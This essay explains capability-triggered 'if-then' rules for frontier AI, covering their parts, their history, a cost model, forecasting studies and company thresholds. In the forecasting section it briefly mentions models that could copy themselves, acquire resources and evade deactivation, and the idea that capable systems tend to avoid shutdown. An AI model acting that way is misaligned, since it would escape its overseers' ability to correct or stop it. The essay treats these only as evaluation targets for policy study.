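# Capability-triggered rules for AI: obligations that begin only when a model can do specified things

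## What is a capability-triggered rule, and what dispute is it meant to settle?

A capability-triggered rule is a law, treaty or public commitment whose obligations begin only once someone shows that an AI model has a specified capability. Under a simple rule, if a model could talk a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer would have to protect the model from theft and stop users from getting that help. Until then, the developer would have to do little beyond regular testing. When a company or government makes such a rule as a public promise, it is usually called an if-then commitment. Many leading AI companies have made such commitments since 2023, and a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law.

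Supporters offer these rules as a way to settle a dispute over whether to restrain AI before anyone has proved it dangerous or wait for evidence that it is.

### The basic terms

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which a computer adjusts during training in response to the model's mistakes on a vast collection of text, images or other data. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run or retrain the model, so theft of the weights is a central worry. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Lawmakers like it because they can count it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. They mostly use it as a scope test, which determines whom a law covers, whereas a trigger determines when a particular duty begins.

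A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) places frontier models at the top of a wider class called foundation models, which take large amounts of data and compute to build and are used in many different applications. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments. Because "frontier" is a relative term, a model can fall behind the frontier without becoming less dangerous, which is one reason to base rules on what a model can do instead of where it ranks.

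A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when a skilled user tries to get its best performance, since a model that fails a task with one prompt may succeed with another, or with better tools. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a capable model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its users or securing its weights.

### Precaution, wait-and-see and the evidence dilemma

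The best reason for precaution, meaning action before anyone has proved the danger, is that the chance to act may pass. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that the case for strong intervention in a complex system can weaken with time, because a measure that would have worked when information was poor may no longer work once information is good. For example, nobody can recall a model's weights once its developer has published them. In 2024, the AI policy publication Transformer also objected to waiting for proof of a catastrophic capability, since the most convincing proof would be a catastrophe. Scientists can know about a harm before they observe it, as when they predicted both the thinning of the ozone layer and global warming before they detected either.

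People can take the dangers of AI seriously and still prefer to wait before regulating. Their best argument is that lawmakers who do not understand a danger will probably choose the wrong measures, and that those measures will then stay in place. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) argues that "highly committal" policy should meet a high evidentiary standard, because major legislation without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where harms would be severe. But it also concedes that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, and that engineers can design safeguards much more easily once they know how a capability will arise. Compute thresholds are an example of the problem.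 Governments tied duties to training compute, and developers then made large gains by letting models compute for longer while answering, which a count of training operations does not include.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI advances quickly and sometimes unexpectedly, so policymakers often have to decide before much evidence exists. If they act early, their measures may be ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait, society may be unprepared, and a sudden leap in capabilities could even make mitigation impossible. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that evidence arrives slowly partly because the science is immature and partly because developers do not publish some of what they know about their models, including internal test results and safety problems during development. Waiting will not make that information public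 unless developers volunteer it or someone requires them to disclose it.

The dispute combines two disagreements, one about how soon dangerous capabilities will arrive and one about which mistake would be worse. A capability-triggered rule mainly addresses the first, by making it unnecessary to agree on timing. Planners in other fields have long worked this way. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) contrasts "predict-then-act" planning with the "monitor-and-adapt" approach of Dutch flood mitigation and US defence planning. For AI, the monitoring approach means deciding in advance who will do what at which threshold, and using evaluations "as tripwires rather than forecasts". It doesn't settle which mistake is worse, so people who disagree about how bad a needless restriction would be will still disagree about where to set the trigger.

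### The seven parts of a rule

A complete rule has seven parts, and real ones often leave some of them vague. An invented rule about viruses can illustrate them all.

The trigger of a capability-triggered rule is the condition that makes its obligations begin. One example is a model's ability to guide a person with no laboratory training through growing a dangerous virus. Nobody can test this ability directly, because the test would require amateurs to grow dangerous viruses.

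The rule therefore needs a measure and a threshold at which the trigger counts as met. For example, the developer might recruit two hundred people without laboratory training and ask them to grow a harmless virus that requires the same techniques as a dangerous one. Half of them may use the model, and the other half get only a search engine and textbooks. If the drafters consider a success rate of one in ten dangerous, they might set the threshold lower, at five successes among the hundred people with the model and no more than one among the rest. The gap between five and ten is a narrow safety margin, because five successes in a hundred are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent.

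Holden Karnofsky worked through a similar case in a primer that the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, published in September 2024. He noted that trials with volunteers are slow and expensive, so most evaluators use quicker tests that are easier than the real task, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these tests is unlikely to manage the real task, but a good score doesn't show that a model can do it.

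Someone then has to decide whether a model has reached the threshold. In the hypothetical rule, a government testing institute decides using the developer's data and may repeat the trial. Under a voluntary framework, the company usually judges its own model, sometimes with oversight from an internal committee or the board.

Once the model has the capability, the developer must ensure that determined users reliably fail to get the dangerous help from it, and must protect the weights with security that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to defeat. Karnofsky pairs the same two duties because anyone who steals the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

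The deadline is the time by which a developer must meet an obligation. Our developer must have its controls on users working before release and must secure the weights within thirty days of the institute's decision. OpenAI's framework, as reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets an earlier deadline for more dangerous capabilities. A system that reaches "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

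If the safeguards are not ready, the developer must not release the model and must stop training more capable ones until they work. This requirement can be a heavy burden on the developer, but a rule without it is closer to a statement of intent. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an early guide from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, acknowledged that the pause might have to be indefinite for some extreme capabilities.

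Last, the obligation needs a way to end, or developers will go on paying for protection against a danger that has passed. The institute lifts the duties if a new trial shows that the trigger was a false alarm, perhaps because the model had memorised similar tasks. It also lifts them if circumstances have changed, for instance if suppliers of made-to-order DNA now screen customers so well that expert advice no longer helps an amateur much. An exit is easy to forget, and METR's five components of a good policy (limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability) do not include one.

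### How the idea developed

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first company policy of this type on 19 September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens. The company acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect, because the top biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist, whereas the upper AI levels covered systems that nobody had built. It said it would therefore be "building the airplane while flying it". *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government's call for such policies, highlighted the company's commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

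METR, then called ARC Evals, published its general guide a week later. It wanted other developers to adopt such policies and hoped their experience would serve as practice for later regulation, but it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Some readers worried that the guide made these policies sound like a good substitute for regulation, so METR revised it a month later to make clear that it did not mean this.

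In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from the United States, China, Europe, the Middle East and elsewhere signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, AGORA database copy). They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. A company may define its thresholds by estimates of risk or by the setting in which a model is used, as well as by capability, so not every Seoul threshold is a capability trigger. The next day, 27 nations and the European Union agreed to work towards shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

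Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, wrote the fullest general account of it that September. He borrowed the phrase "if-then commitments" from an earlier paper and described the voluntary versions as prototypes that regulators might be able to build on in about two years. He also wrote that the framework suits discrete, preventable catastrophes much better than harms that build up over many small incidents.

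In the same month, Bommasani and colleagues called for a "blueprint" that would map conditions, such as specific model capabilities or demonstrated harms, to candidate policy responses. They reasoned that people who disagree about how likely an outcome is may still agree on what to do if it happens. Transformer immediately noted the close resemblance to Karnofsky's proposal. The resemblance is interesting because Bommasani and colleagues wanted a high standard of evidence before any far-reaching law. They had only proposed a blueprint, not written one, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises the milestones towards it as "extremely easy to agree with".

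By 2026, if-then commitments had become standard. Bengio and colleagues describe them as a key part of the safety frameworks that frontier developers publish, and count twelve companies that issued or updated such a framework in 2025. The obligations these commitments trigger vary widely. At OpenAI's "Critical" level, development must halt until specified safeguards are in place. At the top of NVIDIA's five-point scale, the company must complete a detailed risk assessment and get approval from an independent committee, such as its AI ethics committee.

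### Promises, statutes and treaties

The same seven parts can appear in a company's promise, a statute or a treaty, and their force depends on who can change the text and who enforces it.

A company can change its own promises. The Seoul signatories explicitly reserved the right to do so, stating that their approaches "may evolve" as long as they explain the changes publicly. METR suggested a clause letting a developer keep scaling if rivals' scaling posed unacceptable risks and every other remedy had failed, on condition that it openly admitted its own scaling was no longer safe. Employees and critics can object when a company breaks its word, but outsiders ordinarily can't make it comply, even if a government was present at the signing. In October 2026 the White House and leading AI companies released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI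 Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a voluntary path towards self-regulation.

Only a legislature can change a statute, though it may let a regulator adjust the thresholds. Regulators and courts enforce the statute whether or not the company agrees. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists some of the enforcement tools: fines scaled to revenue, a ban on outside deployment until the company complies, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent what their systems can do. The paper also notes that rules about what a system does are well targeted but depend on companies' own reports, which regulators cannot easily verify.

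A treaty applies across borders, and its member states can normally change it only by agreement among themselves. Those states are also largely responsible for enforcing it, through pressure such as sanctions. The governments' statement at Seoul was weaker than a treaty because it set a goal of developing thresholds but did not impose any.

Some approaches combine legislation with rules that companies set themselves. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required companies to write if-then commitments and keep them, but let them decide the content. Transformer favoured that arrangement. It argued that nobody yet knew enough to fix particular triggers in law, but that a legislature that started work only after a model had crossed one might need another two years. Anthropic adopted its 2023 policy unilaterally but now wants legislation as well. In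 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for AI statutes and listed the company's voluntary steps towards them.

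## Why might optimists and pessimists both accept such a rule?

People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can accept the same rule if each expects a good result from it. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky reasons that someone who thinks a model could soon help a novice build a weapon of mass destruction expects the rule to bring important safeguards soon. Someone who thinks this is very distant expects developers to do little more than run evaluations. They only need to agree that a model with the capability would need the safeguards.

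That agreement depends on a second forecast, of how much harm the capability would do, and people disagree about that too. A small calculation separates the two forecasts.

### The expected-cost calculation

Let q be the chance that the capability arrives, h the chance of disaster if it arrives without safeguards, and L the loss from the disaster. Without safeguards, the expected loss is qhL. Safeguards cost K and remove a share e of the risk. The rule also has an ongoing cost, m, for testing, reporting and staff, which developers pay whether or not the capability arrives.

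Under the rule, developers buy the safeguards only if the capability arrives. Compared with doing nothing, the rule is therefore worth

q(heL − K) − m.

Acting now prevents the same expected loss, but developers pay for the safeguards in every case. It is worth

qheL − K.

Suppose L is 1000, K is 50, m is 1 and e is 0.8. The unit could be billions of dollars. Three people who accept these figures but disagree about q and h would value the two policies as follows.

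| | Chance of arrival (q) | Chance of disaster if it arrives (h) | Value of the rule | Value of acting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubter about arrival | 0.05 | 0.2 | 4.5 | −42 |
| Pessimist | 0.9 | 0.3 | 170 | 166 |
| Doubter about harm | 0.9 | 0.02 | −31.6 | −35.6 |

Someone who doubts that the capability will arrive and a pessimist can both accept the rule. The doubter thinks that if the capability came, safeguards costing 50 would prevent an expected loss of 160. A 5 per cent chance of that surplus of 110 is worth 5.5, which exceeds the standing cost of 1. Acting now would mean paying 50 for certain to prevent an expected loss of 8. The pessimist has little reason to wait, but still slightly prefers the rule because there is a one in ten chance that nobody will ever need the safeguards.

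Someone who expects the capability as confidently as the pessimist does, but thinks it would seldom lead to disaster, can't accept the rule. By this person's estimate, the safeguards would cost 50 and prevent an expected loss of only 16. Making the safeguards conditional on the capability helps little, because this person is 90 per cent sure that it will arrive.

Subtracting one formula from the other gives (1 − q)K − m, which contains neither h nor L. So if safeguards work equally well early and late, the size of the danger doesn't affect whether the rule is better than acting now. With these figures, the rule is better for anyone who puts the chance of arrival below 98 per cent. The danger does affect whether the rule is better than doing nothing, which requires heL to be greater than K + m/q. That means h must be at least 6.4 per cent for someone who puts q at 0.9, and at least 8.75 per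 cent for someone who puts it at 0.05. So for the testing to be worth the money, a person who doubts that the capability will arrive has to be slightly more afraid of it than a person who expects it.

### Late triggers and early preparation

A small loss of effectiveness from a late trigger would reverse the pessimist's preference for the rule. The rule's lead over early action was only 4, and it disappears if e, the effectiveness of the safeguards, falls from 0.8 to about 0.785 under the rule but stays at 0.8 for early action. If a late trigger halves e to 0.4, the rule is worth only 62 to the pessimist, against 166 for acting now. Because tests take time and safeguards often take longer, a pessimist will usually regard the rule as second best. The rule still beats doing nothing unless e falls below about 0.17, so a pessimist can reasonably support it where early action has no political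 chance and oppose it where it would displace something stronger.

Preparing early protects the pessimist against delay but adds an expense for the doubter about arrival. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues for "building the brakes", or creating the option to restrain AI development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, acknowledges possible harms such as concentrated power and ground lost to authoritarian states. Creating the option also costs money before anyone uses it. Suppose developers have to spend 5 of the 50 in advance. The rule is still worth 169.5 to the pessimist, but the doubter about arrival now loses 0.25 from it. In this example, the compromise fails once developers must spend about a tenth of the total up front.

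### Where the main camps stand

Karnofsky stated the assumption about harm openly. He wrote that whether any if-then commitment is wise depends on the specific risk, and he provisionally assumed a version of the weapons rule whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. He also described experiments that could test the assumption before any model has the capability. A human expert plays a future model and advises volunteers by chat, while a control group works alone. If the advice makes little difference, h is low, and a model that gives equally good advice should worry people less.

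Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are closer to the doubter about harm. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly even when inventions come fast. They also argue that nobody can tell how dangerous a model is by studying it in isolation, since the harm depends on who uses it and what defences surround it. They would therefore learn little about h from a capability test alone. They would also set K high, since they think restricting who may hold powerful models makes society less resilient. The parts of a capability-triggered rule that produce information should appeal to them most, and those parts belong to the standing cost.

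Advocates of an immediate pause may instead object that the required safeguards would not work. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call for an international halt because, they argue, nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI safe. On that view, ordinary safeguards do almost nothing to reduce the risk, so a rule that requires them is worthless however early it takes effect. A rule that stops development when safeguards fail is more attractive, but only to those who believe that governments and companies would really stop.

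An immediate halt also costs far more than the 50 in the example, because it delays the benefits of AI along with the dangers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert predicts 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. These figures compare two speeds of progress, so they are much more relevant to a long pause than to a requirement to secure a model's weights.

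Some enthusiasts for fast progress favour pacing, which means deliberately delaying when developers build models of a given capability. Rao (2026) offers the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*. Anyone who takes that literally would set K, the cost of safeguards, near zero or even below it, and could accept restraint without fearing the capability. In the example, the person who doubts the harm would also accept the rule if K fell below about 15, because they would then gain from it. Lowering K can therefore produce agreement where making the safeguards conditional cannot.

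### What would change forecasters' minds

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to find out how much of the dispute future evidence could settle. In spring 2023 they brought together eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and eleven specialists who were worried about AI. The researchers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the change in the gap between the groups is more informative than its size, which is weak evidence about experts in general. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well. But the median sceptic's estimate that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose only from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. The median worried participant's estimate fell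 from 25 to 20 per cent, partly because governments had begun to pay attention to the risk.

The sceptics and the worried group gave nearly the same median chance, 90 and 88 per cent respectively, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains. They disagreed about what would follow, and how soon. The sceptics gave a median chance of 30 per cent, and the worried group 40 per cent, to a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being.

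Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates most. The crux that would best narrow the gap closely resembles a capability trigger. The question was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude that leading models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation in the wild. If the answer were yes, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent, while the median worried participant's would stay at 25. If it were no, the worried participant's estimate would fall to about 23. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap on average from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 per cent. Most of that expected narrowing comes from the possibility that the answer is no. A yes would widen this pair's gap to 30 points, because the worried member would become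 much more worried and the sceptic's estimate would barely change.

People with different forecasts can still favour the same policy, however. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of most of humanity dying. The calculation allows for this because it multiplies the probability of harm by the size of the loss, L. If L is 10,000 instead of 1000, the doubter about harm gains 98 from the rule. That will persuade people who accept the larger figure, but not those who distrust any argument that multiplies a small, speculative probability by an enormous loss.

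METR (2025) found the same split in a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, which it ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts first gave a median chance of 20 per cent that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, and the superforecasters gave 8 per cent. When both groups assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the experts' median barely changed, at 20.5 per cent, but the superforecasters' rose to 18 per cent. That one test result would remove most of their disagreement about whether progress would accelerate.

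The disagreement about consequences did not narrow in the same way. METR also asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. The experts' median probabilities were all above 18 per cent, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5 per cent. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. The sample was tiny and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the pattern matches that of the earlier study, which used different questions and a different design.

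By 2026 the disagreement between experts and superforecasters about the arrival of artificial general intelligence had narrowed further. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups gave a median 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it exists. The definition required a system to outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If it comes, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. A capability-triggered rule is less useful as a compromise between people who already agree about arrival.

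The two forecasts are also less independent than they appear in the calculation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Both optimists and pessimists explained that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. Someone who expects a capability to come late may therefore also expect it to do less harm, and may be less willing to accept the rule than the first row of the table suggests.

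Optimists and pessimists agree more about smaller disasters. The same survey asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62 per cent and the median superforecaster at 70 per cent. The two sides therefore disagree less about the risk behind rules aimed at harms of that size than about the risk behind rules aimed at extinction.

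Past accuracy does not show whom to believe about the larger harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions, resolved by mid-2025, from a tournament with 169 participants. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on these questions.

### Estimates for biological weapons

Forecasts of biological risk provide some real values for the symbols. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Even if such an epidemic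 killed only 100,000 people, that increase would amount to 1,200 expected deaths a year.

The experts were optimistic about safeguards. In a second scenario, where AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25 per cent. With safeguards it fell to 0.4 per cent, which removes about nine-tenths of the increase (an e of roughly 0.9). But these safeguards included a legal duty on suppliers of made-to-order DNA to screen their customers and orders, so a rule that binds only AI developers would achieve less.

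Most of the forecasters expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The forecasters were wrong about the date by at least five years, but they had already estimated how much the capability would matter. Supporters designed capability-triggered rules for this situation.

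### Do people reinterpret a trigger once a model has met it?

One objection is that people may revise such estimates once a model has the capability. A sceptic who once called it alarming may decide that the test was too easy or that the real danger was always something else. There is a hint of this in biology. After o3's result, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent, the same as the earlier panel's baseline, even though that panel had predicted five times that risk if AI matched the virologists. The two panels had different members and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, so we can't tell how many individuals changed their minds.

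Supporters can reply that precise wording, agreed in advance, leaves less room for this. Rosenberg and colleagues have evidence that wording matters. Both of their groups cared about instrumental convergence, the idea that capable systems will tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown whatever their ultimate goals. But a question about whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of it changed neither group's median. One participant complained that the answer depended on "who's judging". The question about METR's conclusions concerned much the same danger but named specific abilities and a type of evaluator, and it became the best crux in the study.

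A trigger that depends on the opinion of experts from one camp is also likely to leave the other camp unmoved. If well-known alignment researchers, who study how to make AI do what people intend, had halved their own estimates of the chance of catastrophe, the median worried participant's estimate would have fallen from 25 to 6 per cent, but the median sceptic's would not have changed.

The best test of the reply so far is a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, some with only the internet and others with AI models as well. Parry and colleagues had asked their forecasters beforehand what various results would mean for the risk of an outbreak. The median forecaster expected 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the three core tasks, against 12 per cent of the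 internet-only group. In fact, 5.2 per cent of the AI group and 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group did so, a difference that was not statistically significant. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and the range of estimates became much narrower, though the forecasters had also seen one another's predictions by then.

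That result was reassuring, and an alarming one would be a harder test of the forecasters' consistency. They have said that their median estimate would rise to 0.7 per cent if a later trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it.

Precise wording can settle whether a model has met the threshold, but not how much anyone should care. One sceptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues explained in advance why even a yes on the METR question would not be very worrying. The model might have the abilities in a "Yes, but only barely" form, it might never harm anyone, and people would probably respond by improving their safeguards. Under a binding rule, the obligations begin when a model meets the threshold, even if the doubters still think the danger is small. This works only as long as the doubters cannot rewrite the rule.

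## Which capabilities should set off the obligations?

A trigger that binds people who disagree must be worded so that they can accept it in advance and an evaluator can apply it later. Drafters start with a harm they fear, identify the step towards it that AI would make easier, and describe the capability that AI would need to do this. They then choose a test for that capability and set a cut-off. Companies publish a good deal about the harm and the capability, but much less about the test and the cut-off.

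### From a harm to a cut-off

Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons is a good example because the company has revised it and tried to measure it. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the harm as an event with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19.

The drafters then have to ask what prevents such an event now. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) divide a biological attack into six stages and multiply the chances of getting through each one. If an attacker has a 1 in 4 chance of planning correctly and a 1 in 1,000 chance of managing everything else, perfect advice on planning would raise the overall chance from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 1,000. No planning advice could raise it further. Anterola and colleagues therefore want the trigger to depend on the stages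 where attackers now fail, which mostly require materials and hands-on skill. They warn that these stages may not keep stopping attackers, since laboratory automation is making some of them easier.

Anthropic considers scarce expertise the main barrier and defines the capability accordingly. A model crosses the threshold if it lets a well-resourced team complete the whole process, from design to release, without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs, and "otherwise" means in a world where the best AI models are those of 2023.

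Anthropic (2026) adopted this wording in May to "better track the threat model of concern". The old text covered models that could "significantly help" such teams. Anterola and colleagues report that a month before the revision, Anthropic had conceded that many models already met that description if it was read literally.

Anthropic has run trials of uplift, which is how much a model improves people's performance, and scored the resulting laboratory protocols. It set a cut-off of twofold uplift in advance. Claude Opus 4 reached 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, reached 1.97. Evaluators then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the company gave no confidence intervals, so a score of 1.97 is weak evidence that the model was below the cut-off.

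The current policy does not set a test or a cut-off. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will be decisive. It recommends instead that a developer make a "strong argument" that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause such a catastrophe. It admits that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment.

### Karnofsky's tripwires

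Companies had published their triggering capabilities with little explanation. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) tried to explain how one might choose these capabilities, which he called tripwires. He drew on rough estimates of damage and on conversations with company teams, the American and British AI safety institutes, and subject experts. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI.

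Karnofsky wants each tripwire to be based on a plausible account of how a model would add to existing risks. The capability should be one that might emerge fairly soon, and its description should guide test design. The possible damage must also be very high, and he looked for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. This rules out some obvious candidates, because society responds to early incidents. If AI made fraud easier, for example, banks might improve their detection before losses grew very large.

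His remaining criterion is that the safeguards should be hard to put in place. If a cheap precaution removes a danger, developers should take it now, because the expected saving from waiting is too small to cover the ongoing cost of testing.

He proposed six tripwires:

- advising a non-expert well enough to produce and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- raising moderately resourced state weapons programmes to the level of a well-resourced team of top experts
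- raising a moderately resourced state's remote cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws
- dramatically lowering the cost of professional persuasion, for instance per vote changed
- doing the work of a top AI company's main research teams at similar cost, or otherwise causing a dramatic acceleration in AI progress

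Karnofsky thought the case for very high damage was probably weaker for the two cyber tripwires than for some of the others.

He paired each one with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that someone could run within about a year. For persuasion, an expert would use AI to design a campaign, and researchers would compare the campaign's effect on randomly assigned volunteers with that of traditional methods. A model that passed might still be harmless in practice, but nobody would have a feasible way to check, so he argued developers should act as though it might well have the capability. The limit eval also gives designers of cheaper tests a clear goal.

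### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is the amount of expected harm considered acceptable, while a capability threshold is what a model must be able to do before the obligations begin. Anterola and colleagues use estimates of harm to set capability thresholds, but not to decide directly whether a company may release a model. This approach follows a 2024 paper by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung.

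To estimate losses from cyberattacks, for example, they multiply the number of attempts, the chance of success and the loss per success for each type of attack. In one of ten such calculations, AI adds 5,000 ransomware attempts a year against large companies, of which 60 per cent succeed and cause losses of $4 million each, for a total of $12 billion. The ten types of attack add up to $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

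This total is far above $1 billion, the property-damage figure in California's SB 53, although the law applies that figure to a single incident. But nearly three-quarters of the total comes from simple, high-volume crimes such as phishing. By the same method, a model that could never complete a serious intrusion by itself would still add $49.9 billion. A risk threshold of $1 billion a year would therefore have covered much weaker models, and it is no help in setting a threshold for serious intrusion. Anterola and colleagues accept that their proposed trigger does not depend on the dollar figures.

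The inputs are also very uncertain. The baseline for world cybercrime, $500 billion a year, has a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Two ways of estimating the success rate for one type of attack give 8.4 per cent and 60 per cent.

Capability thresholds are more practical for a regulator than risk thresholds because an inspector can repeat a test but can't observe an expected loss. A company that disliked a risk estimate could also dispute every number behind it. The regulator still needs the idea of risk to justify the burden of the obligations. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk by its results, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and companies' frameworks then name the capabilities that might lead to those results.

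A capability threshold alone also doesn't account for who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues estimate that restricting a model to vetted users would reduce the added harm from $67.9 billion to about $0.3 billion, even though its capability would be the same. The lower figure depends on their own guesses about how well vetting works.

### How three companies word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older than Anthropic's current policy, but OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of how the company manages the most serious risks. The table compares both with the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

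| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds | "High": meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| New or more advanced weapons | Substitutes for scarce, world-leading specialists | "Critical": lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering without people | No separate threshold |
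| Cyber operations | No threshold | "High": automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. "Critical": does so against many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Automated AI research | Replaces all research staff at competitive cost, or doubles the rate of AI progress | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

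OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agree most about known weapons, though more on wording than on measurements. Google DeepMind's weapons and cyber thresholds refer to expected harm, so they are partly risk thresholds. A model could reach OpenAI's "High" level for cyber operations without reaching Google DeepMind's cyber threshold. The fixed dates in OpenAI's and Anthropic's wording are useful because they keep the baseline constant. If evaluators compared each model only with its predecessor, a long series of small improvements might never count as significant.

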